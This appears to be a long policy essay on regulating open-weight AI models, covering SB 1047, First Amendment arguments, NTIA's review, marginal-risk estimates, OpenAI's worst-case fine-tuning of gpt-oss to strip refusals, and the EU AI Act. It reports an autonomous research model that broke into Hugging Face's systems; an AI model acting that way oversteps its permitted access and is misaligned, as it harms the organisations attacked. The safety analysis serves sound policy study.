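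The three law professors defended the bill's constitutionality, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. They acknowledged that a developer who released weights openly probably could not take adequate precautions. Most precautions work only while the developer runs the model itself, so a developer who wanted to publish weights realistically had to certify that the model lacked the capability. That was also hard, because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may not have tried the right prompt or retraining.

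The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed amendments in June that removed the certification option. Under the final text, every developer of a covered model had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan before training began. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

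The safety plan also had to address what other people might do to the model, including fine-tuning it and removing its safeguards. This would have made it very hard to publish the weights of a model that was safe only because it refused dangerous requests, though a developer could still have published a model that stayed harmless after such changes. The committee assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch, because the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled.

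The committee also denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and the final text supports that reading. The bill required a developer to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release, but not to get permission beforehand. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, so a judge might have blocked a release in advance. A developer unsure what a court would consider unreasonable might have kept its weights private even without a court order.

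### The veto and the turn to transparency

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

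Newsom's point about size is persuasive because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. His point about settings suits closed models better than open ones, because someone who publishes weights cannot know where people will use them. He called for a "delicate balance" and for rules based on evidence, but he did not mention open weights or free speech, so the veto did not address the constitutional question.

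Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their methods for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, to report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the rest closer to California's law.

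A developer can obey both laws and still publish any weights it likes. Companies may object to compulsory disclosure on free speech grounds, but those objections concern what a company must say about its model. A lawsuit over either law is therefore unlikely to settle whether weights are speech.

### Can weights express anything?

Rozenshtein had taken up the question in April 2024, in response to a group of digital rights organisations and academics who had warned NTIA that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. In his view, code lies on a spectrum. Programmers use some of it to explain ideas to one another, while some only makes a machine do something. He illustrates this with a toy model. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code that creates it, but its weights are just a list of numbers.

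Salib and colleagues made this argument against critics of SB 1047. No human writes weights, because an automated training process produces them. Hardly anyone can read them, and leading researchers needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to interpret one medium-sized model. To decide whether conduct is expressive, courts ask whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether an audience would likely understand it. Salib and colleagues argue that weights fail both parts of this test. They add that SB 1047 restricted weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive.

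One reply is that weights are scientific data. Nobody learns much by reading the raw output of a seismograph either, yet a court might well protect it. Rozenshtein answers that data describe the world, whereas people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. But the two categories overlap, since the genetic sequence of a virus describes the virus and a laboratory can also use it to build one. If protection depends on the main use, the same file could gain or lose protection as its users change.

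The argument that weights aren't speech because they are functional is stronger than the argument that they aren't speech because people can't read them. Interpretability researchers study weights to learn from them, and their tools may improve enough to make weights more readable, but people would still download weights mainly to run them. Function also has a large role in Judge Krause's test for computer code in the New Jersey gun case. Two researchers who exchange a small model to check a finding have a fair claim to be communicating, and a stronger one than a company that posts a chatbot for the public.

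### A library turned into numbers

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, though only for language models. Paradis separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts have given governments considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for evading tax or making drugs. A language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human writing, and developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts.

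Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation on social media. The Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a developer's selection of training data differently from a newspaper's selection of letters or a platform's selection of posts.

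He also uses this to answer the claim that nobody writes weights, since people direct what the machine learns. On whether anyone can read weights, he observes that nearly all electronic speech is unintelligible in its raw form, including the marks that encode a song on a compact disc. Courts protect music as fully as lyrics, even though music has no literal meaning. He also argues that weights carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC.

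The comparison with a disc fails because a disc player reproduces the song that a musician recorded, while a language model produces sentences that nobody put into it, some of which contradict each other. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts its data far more than a compressed recording does, but doubts that this matters under existing law. *NetChoice* does not settle the point. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand moderation over to an AI tool.

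Even so, Paradis has identified a real burden. Filtering the training data protects open weights better than adding safeguards later, so SB 1047 would probably have pushed open developers to omit certain scientific texts. Deciding which texts to omit is the part of training most likely to count as an editorial choice.

The two camps agree about censorship of opinions. Paradis describes Chinese audits that check whether models express approved ideas, and says these restrictions show that models contain ideas. Salib and colleagues think American courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. The camps disagree about laws that limit a dangerous capability without restricting opinions.

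### Which test would apply

Paradis concludes too quickly that strict scrutiny applies once weights count as pure speech. A law must usually be content-based to trigger it, as the TikTok ruling confirmed after he wrote, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not depend on subject matter.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm was more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It mentioned "precise instructions" for cyberattacks, and whether a harm counted could depend on whether people could find the same information elsewhere. A judge could hardly decide that without examining what the model had told its user.

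Salib and colleagues nevertheless think courts would have applied intermediate scrutiny to the bill and upheld it. The Supreme Court has accepted even the prevention of petty crime as a substantial government interest. Salib and colleagues compare the bill to a ban on fires in a dry year, which can temporarily stop protesters from burning effigies without violating their rights. They concede that California could have gone too far, for example if regulators had rejected every certification unread or deliberately set standards that no model could meet.

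If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass casualties, but it would have more trouble showing that the law was narrowly tailored. Newsom objected that the bill ignored small models, and that omission would weaken the state's case because a law that leaves out an equally dangerous source of harm looks poorly tailored. The state would also have to explain why a measure milder than a ban, such as staged release, would not be enough.

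Paradis acknowledges that a law can survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A state defending a limit on open weights would surely cite that case. But the ban in *Holder* covered help given to known groups and left people free to speak on their own, and a developer who posts weights publicly is not working with anyone in particular.

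### The rights of users and listeners

Users could have a claim even if developers lose. Rozenshtein compares models to video games. He thinks a game's object code is not itself protected, but that the government still could not ban the game, because players have a right to play it. He doubts that this gives anyone a right to download weights. Most people use ChatGPT and similar services without downloading a model, so restricting weights would not stop that use.

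That answer was stronger in April 2024 than it is now. According to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), open-weight models were surging in popularity in the United States by October 2026. Someone who wants help with an essay would lose little from a ban on open release, but an interpretability researcher could lose access to the models they study. Rozenshtein also accepts that someone could publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though he expects the government to win if its reason for the rule was important and unrelated to the protest.

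Listeners, who want to read what a model produces, face a further difficulty because a model's answers may not be speech. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text. In their joint article, Salib and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT describing the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm. OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it, and the user is asking because they don't know either. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue similarly in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that models intend nothing, so their outputs are not speech and users cannot claim a free speech right to receive them.

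The best precedent for listeners' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The case suggests that a reader can have a right even when the writer has none. But people had written that propaganda and meant something by it, so the decision does not refute Atkinson and colleagues. Salib and colleagues give listeners a little more by accepting that limits on a model's output can affect their rights, though they think courts should then apply a deferential test.

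In 2025, a Florida trial judge considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", a line Barthold quotes with dismay in TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). But she was ruling at an early stage and left room for the company to make a better argument later. The parties settled before any appeals court could consider the question.

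### Licensing models and classifying research

No court has yet decided whether model weights are speech, and the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether even ordinary software is. Legislators therefore have to write rules without knowing which test a ban on open release would have to pass, whether requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint, or whether users have any right to download them.

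*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines two policies that would go further than SB 1047. One would require developers to get a licence for a model, and the other would let the government classify AI research as secret. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, supervised the work. The institute presents it as a starting point because constitutional law is outside its expertise.

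A licensing scheme in which officials put each model through set tests before release could survive a First Amendment challenge, since a court might regard tests for dangerous behaviour as content-neutral. But the state would have trouble keeping the tests neutral. Testers judge a language model mostly by reading its text, and a developer who retrains a model to pass may change how it talks about unrelated subjects.

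A licensing agency would also need legal authority and a process that holds up in court. Mark adds that the law should define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because due process protects such interests. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will argue that refusing it a license takes away something valuable. Thorlin (2026) likewise finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

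Classification raises the harder constitutional problem. Presidential orders let officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. To make a private laboratory's discovery secret, Congress would probably need to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule. That law would cover algorithms, training methods and the papers explaining them, which researchers write for other people to read. The argument that weights are not speech does not extend to this material. Rozenshtein himself contrasts weights with "the academic research and human-readable source code used to develop them".

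An order to withhold such a paper because of its subject would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. When it sued *The Progressive*, it could at least point to a weapon that everyone knew was catastrophic. Mark found no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. A paper on efficient training also does no harm until someone spends heavily to train a model with its method and someone misuses that model.

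A serious argument for secrecy is that a method can do more lasting damage than a model. Suppose a paper showed how to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power. A computing threshold like SB 1047's could then miss every model built that way, and withholding any one set of weights would achieve little. But secrecy would also keep the method from people working on safety, and a public trial over a secret can reveal more of it.

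### What a fair licence would need

The safeguards that Judge Patel found missing from the encryption rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship system could delay a film for too long and made the exhibitor fight for his rights in court. Together with later cases, *Freedman* gives four requirements, each of which would be awkward to meet for model weights:

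- The law must give clear standards for refusing a licence. "Unreasonable risk" leaves officials wide discretion, while a named test with a pass mark is clearer but may be out of date within months.
- Officials must decide quickly. A six-month review could use up much of a release's value, because newer models may overtake it.
- A court must be available to review the decision promptly. Judges might have to examine secret evidence about weapons.
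- The state must prove that a refusal is justified.

The full set of procedures applies to licences that depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let a city require permits for large park events without all of them, though it still expected adequate standards and access to a court. Courts might be as lenient about a licence that depended only on how much computing a developer had used, but they might not be if it depended on a model's answers about pathogens.

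The federal government's current oversight of AI models does not clearly meet even the looser standard. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it covers. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that officials can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute, fixed thresholds or published reasons. It warns that this or a later administration could use the same power against a company it considers "too woke".

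Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. One good reason to agree is that adding these safeguards in advance takes much less work than rebuilding a system after losing in court. Another is that delay, favouritism and political retaliation harm developers and users even if a file of weights expresses nothing. Mark similarly advises policymakers to assume a high level of protection when they design the rules.

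A government worried about catastrophe will find the burden of proof the hardest safeguard to accept. If the tests are still inconclusive at the deadline, the state loses and the developer may publish weights that nobody can recall. The censors in *Freedman* did not face this risk, because a cinema can stop showing a film. Legislators could reduce the danger by letting a judge extend the deadline once, for a short fixed period, when officials present specific evidence about the model. This would delay some harmless models by a few weeks.

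## Measuring added risk in the US review of 2024 and the gpt-oss release

Fairly refusing a licence for a model would require an estimate of how much harm its release would add. A US government agency tried to estimate this in 2024 for open-weight models in general, and OpenAI tried in 2025 for a model it was about to publish.

### The government's review

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and report on their risks, benefits and possible regulation. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, ran the consultation, holding two public events and receiving 332 written comments. In July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which compared three policies. The most permissive was to accept or promote openness, for instance through subsidies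 and government purchasing. The strictest was to restrict release through measures such as bans, export controls, compulsory staged release or a licence that developers need before publishing.

NTIA chose the middle course, monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wrote that no model of either kind then gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. By 2025 that finding was out of date, because several companies' own tests could no longer rule out such help.

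The agency also argued that a ban would cut off evidence, because researchers learn about open models by using them. This is a good reason not to restrict weak models, but it is a poor reason not to restrict a model that might be dangerous, because the weights cannot be recalled after release.

NTIA weighed risks against benefits. It wanted the government to consider intervening only when a model's added risks "substantially outweigh" its added benefits, and it wanted significant evidence before any limit on access. In practice, that favours publication almost as much as a legal presumption does. But the agency based this preference for publication on uncertainty, so new evidence could remove it, whereas the government would still have to overcome a legal right to publish.

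To monitor the risks, officials would collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one and list possible responses. If they worried that models might let more people build a weapon, they would track what knowledge and materials a person would need to build one and how much of that knowledge a model could supply. Once an indicator passed its threshold, they might restrict the weights or the materials. NTIA left the government to work out the thresholds later, and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

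President Trump rescinded the order behind the review in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues record. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that British and American officials had recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism existed for using it.

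### Added to what?

NTIA counted only marginal risks, meaning those greater than the risk from each of three alternatives: similar models with private weights, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. Without the last comparison, a government might ban a model that is no riskier than one anybody can already download.

In its simplest form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

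where expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. Everything depends on the second term. An evaluator can measure the baseline, meaning what existing tools allow today, by testing those tools. The counterfactual, meaning what would happen over the following months if the developer held back, has to be forecast.

Estimates of added risk can differ greatly depending on whether a model is compared with the tools available today or with those that would soon be available anyway. Suppose a new model would cause $40 million of fraud a year that existing tools could not. Compared with today's tools, it adds $40 million a year for as long as people use it. But if a rival is certain to publish an equivalent in three months, the second comparison counts only three months of added fraud, or $10 million. A developer who wants to publish therefore has an incentive to predict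 that a rival will soon release an equivalent model.

Evaluators also disagree about baselines. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared counterfactual, which is often hard to establish. Two careful teams could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one compared it with a search engine and the other with the previous month's best open model.

Most researchers study models that developers have already released, so they learn little about models still to come. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model had been released. Its main answer was to test closed models, because open ones usually gain the same abilities later.

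### When small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues object that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a regulator approves any release that raises it by no more than a tenth. If each model raises it by the full tenth, the first brings it to 1.1 in 1,000 and the second to 1.21 in 1,000. After 24 releases, all allowed under the rule, the chance has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁴, or almost ten, to nearly 1 in 100.

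A fixed ceiling would prevent this drift. If the regulator refused to let the chance rise above 2 in 1,000, it would reject the eighth release, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. But the eighth developer could reasonably complain that its model was no worse than the seven before it. The regulator would also have to estimate the total risk, which is harder than comparing two models. The total can also fall, for instance when software companies fix the flaws that attackers were using, so the number of acceptable releases would change over time.

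Marginal risk can mislead even when there are only two releases. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, because the other will publish anyway. If both rely on this argument, both publish, and the public bears the whole increase in risk. The measure is reasonable for one company that cannot influence its rivals, but a government that could stop both should compare a world with both models to a world with neither.

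### OpenAI's worst case

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes this decision as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases. OpenAI published the full weights later in 2019 but released no other open-weight language models until gpt-oss in August 2025.

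Developers of open models had usually tested how often a new model refused unsafe requests, but this reveals little about a model that users can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked what a determined attacker could make gpt-oss do. They trained versions of the model to stop refusing and to score as highly as possible on tests of biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

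They compared the results with those of open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which attackers could already download. To gauge absolute danger, they also compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

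In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It scored below the benchmark for strong human experts, 54 per cent, at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

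Retraining made less difference in computer security. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the main tests, except in simulated networks, where they all scored zero because no model completed any exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

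The retrained version of gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests, so the refusal training had given little protection against this attacker. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. Reducing the amount of biology in the training data seems to achieve much less than removing all the dangerous material.

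### How much the test proved

The comparison with other open models probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues compared the worst case for their own model with the ordinary performance of the Chinese models, which they did not retrain. An attacker could presumably have improved those models too.

The evidence about absolute danger is weaker. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. Some results were uncertain by several percentage points. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so a good score does not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

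The comparison with o3 is also only partly reassuring, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and cut off anyone who abused it. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody supervises them. By that standard, an open model that is only as capable as o3 could still be too dangerous to publish.

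OpenAI invited outside criticism, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. But it would consider only suggestions that its staff could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

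Wallace and colleagues measured possible harm but did not estimate the benefits to researchers, businesses or defenders, or OpenAI's commercial gain. They left the final decision to a wider process inside the company. NTIA had listed both benefits and risks but put few numbers on either, and neither its review nor the study produced an overall total of benefits and risks that outsiders could check.

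The study still clearly improved on counting refusals, and other developers could copy it. Its results apply only to one model in the summer of 2025. The authors warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large jump, and that even small open models might eventually cross the "High" threshold.

### How far open models trail

Open models usually reach a given ability some months after closed ones. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" because it gives a government time to respond after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in one that anyone can download.

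The research group Epoch AI produced the most widely quoted estimates, which Özcan et al. and Bengio et al. both use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made separate estimates for cyber capability, which Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

| Date | Evaluator and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, separate estimates for different tasks | 5 to 22 months |
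| 2025 | Epoch AI, an index combining 39 benchmarks | about a year or less |
| January to September 2025 | AISI, internal cyber evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber evaluations | 4 to 7 months |

An average over many subjects can hide a much smaller gap in one of them, so these figures do not form a single trend. Zhang notes that a DeepSeek model from December 2025 matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on many well-known reasoning tests. AISI's two estimates are the easiest to compare, and they suggest the gap in cyber capability has narrowed, but AISI did not publish a model-by-model breakdown for the earlier estimate.

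Price also matters to an attacker. AISI estimated the cost of one long run in a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Commey cautions that these are advertised prices for using the models and leave out the attacker's labour and the difficulty of getting into a real target.

Four to seven months is very little time for a government. The 2024 review alone took nine months from the President's order to publication, and it recommended no restriction. If an agency waited for a closed model to show a dangerous ability before studying the problem, it would probably finish after an open model had caught up. To act in time, officials would need to have chosen their tests, thresholds and legal powers beforehand.

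Not everyone who can download a model can run it, though. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A state agency can operate that much hardware, but a small criminal group or a small hospital might struggle to.

### Whom does withholding delay?

People usually defend withholding a model as a way to gain time. Commey asks who is delayed. Foreign intelligence agencies and organised criminals may steal a closed model, copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A hospital's security team is unlikely to do most of these things. If attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers.

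Commey turns this idea into a mathematical comparison of policies, which rests on four main assumptions:

- the developer keeps to the policy it announces;
- each group finds a substitute independently, at a constant average rate;
- a substitute is either good enough or useless;
- in the basic version, everyone can use a published model immediately.

Let λ be the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the group access at once, so the expected capability that release adds at time t is

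q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, with q equal to 1, then after a year release adds e^(−0.95), or 0.39, to the attackers and e^(−0.70), or 0.50, to the defenders, so withholding the model deprives the defenders of more.

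But a third group, opportunists such as amateur criminals, has almost no other way to get the model, so its λ is close to zero and release adds nearly the full 1.0. Withholding the model would do little to hinder a foreign intelligence agency but would stop most opportunists. A government worried mainly about amateurs making biological weapons could therefore accept this calculation and still oppose release.

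The rates could also be reversed. If attackers needed five years on average and defenders eight months, release would add 0.82 for attackers after a year and only 0.22 for defenders. Nobody has measured the real rates. AISI's lag estimates do not supply them, because they measure when an open model catches up in tests, not when a particular group can use it.

The assumption of independence fits theft better than it fits competition between developers. When a rival publishes an equivalent model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. If that will happen within weeks, withholding a model gives neither side much of an advantage and mostly changes who publishes first. Commey acknowledges that the equations leave out events that affect everyone at once.

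Commey also compared the policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for selected defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These figures are not probabilities. When Commey changed the range of values considered, the share for controlled access varied from 7.7 to 32.3 per cent. The exercise can show which facts would decide the question, but a regulator should not use it to choose a policy.

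Controls on closed models can hinder defenders, as a recent incident showed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted model ready for such emergencies. Defenders could have such a model without its weights being public, or a closed-model provider could give identified incident responders special access.

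### Opening a model in stages

Most proposals for a middle course combine tiered and staged release. Tiered release gives groups different levels of access according to the risk. Staged release usually moves from the developer's own service to vetted outsiders and then to everyone.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full, provided that it would pose an acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. The developer should stage or restrict access to a yellow-zone model and should not release a red-zone model at all. The boundaries depend partly on how well society can cope, so a model that is too dangerous this year might become acceptable once laboratories that make DNA routinely screen their orders. The framework relies on overall judgement rather than a formula, so it is adaptable, but developers can easily interpret it in their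 own favour.

Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, now runs Thinking Machines Lab. The company published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, though Axios notes that it may not do so for later models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that developers test both the model and how prepared the world is for it, release in stages, support defenders, and repeatedly choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It also calls for research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they could, much of the dispute over dual-use models would disappear.

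NTIA's 2024 review found that the evidence supported neither restriction nor a promise never to restrict. Given such evidence, a developer would keep the weights private if it required proof of safety, but publish them if it required proof of danger. Anthony Barrett, in a comment quoted by NTIA, put the burden on developers, saying they should not publish weights until they had reached "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". The proposal is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how much confidence is sufficient.

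Staged release is easier for AI models than it was for the bird flu papers, because outsiders can try a hosted model without holding its weights. A hosted trial can reveal faults and common kinds of abuse, and it gives defenders time to prepare. But it provides limited evidence about what will happen once the weights are released, because people who plan to retrain a model for an attack have no reason to show their intentions while the developer is watching. Estimating what a retrained version could do still requires a test like OpenAI's.

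The trial must also last long enough to be useful. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model's weights 264 days after announcing GPT-2, while Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights after 11 days. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI released the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced them. An obvious fault might show up within 11 days, but few organisations could find and repair their own weaknesses in that time.

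Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about thirteen. A three-month head start then succeeds 42 per cent of the time and a one-year head start 70 per cent. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Commey therefore recommends tying each stage to results, such as tested repairs to important software, instead of to a date. Slow defenders could then delay publication indefinitely,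 so a developer would also want a final deadline.

### Who would set the thresholds?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release, and that outsiders had no way to verify whether either had followed its own safety policy. Commey observes that a developer that sells access gains financially from withholding weights, even when this makes nobody safer. A developer that wants its model to become an industry standard gains from publishing them, while other people are harmed by misuse.

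Özcan and colleagues propose that safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity define the thresholds and that governments turn them into policy. This would be an improvement, because those experts do not profit from the release. But they would still depend on developers for access, and METR's experience shows that developers can grant it on narrow terms. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds before testing and avoid rewriting them for each new model, which would at least stop a company from changing its thresholds after seeing its results.

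Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian MPs that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". When a model passes every test and doubts remain, somebody must therefore decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for the benefits of openness. Technical experts cannot settle that question alone, and an elected government has a better claim to decide than a company or a panel of scientists. In the United States, however, developers could challenge a requirement to test models before publication as a prior restraint.

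## The European Union's AI Act and its exemptions for openness and research

The European Union (EU) already makes developers test the most powerful models before publication. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires them to assess and reduce these models' dangers, whether or not they publish the weights. For less powerful models, the Act mostly requires paperwork, and developers who release a model openly are exempt from about half of it.

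### What an open licence excuses

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission, the EU's executive, relies on them when it enforces the Act. Whoever develops such a model and supplies it in the EU under their own name is its provider, with four main duties:

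- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for obeying copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. It must also cooperate with regulators, according to the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

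Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about use, and may not charge for any of it. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or, as Meta's Llama licences have done, requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. Developers may check who their users are and forbid uses that seriously endanger the public, if they do so proportionately and do not discriminate by country of origin. A model licensed only for research does not qualify either, so a developer that first releases a model to vetted researchers must do all the paperwork until it opens the model to everyone.

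### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The Act's exemptions for openly licensed models do not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely and damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

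The Act lifts transparency duties for open models because they are already fairly transparent. According to the law's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds for exempting a model with systemic risk. This limit is sound because being able to inspect a dangerous model does not stop anyone from misusing it.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training begins. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and obey the stricter rules in the meantime. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. This is right for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

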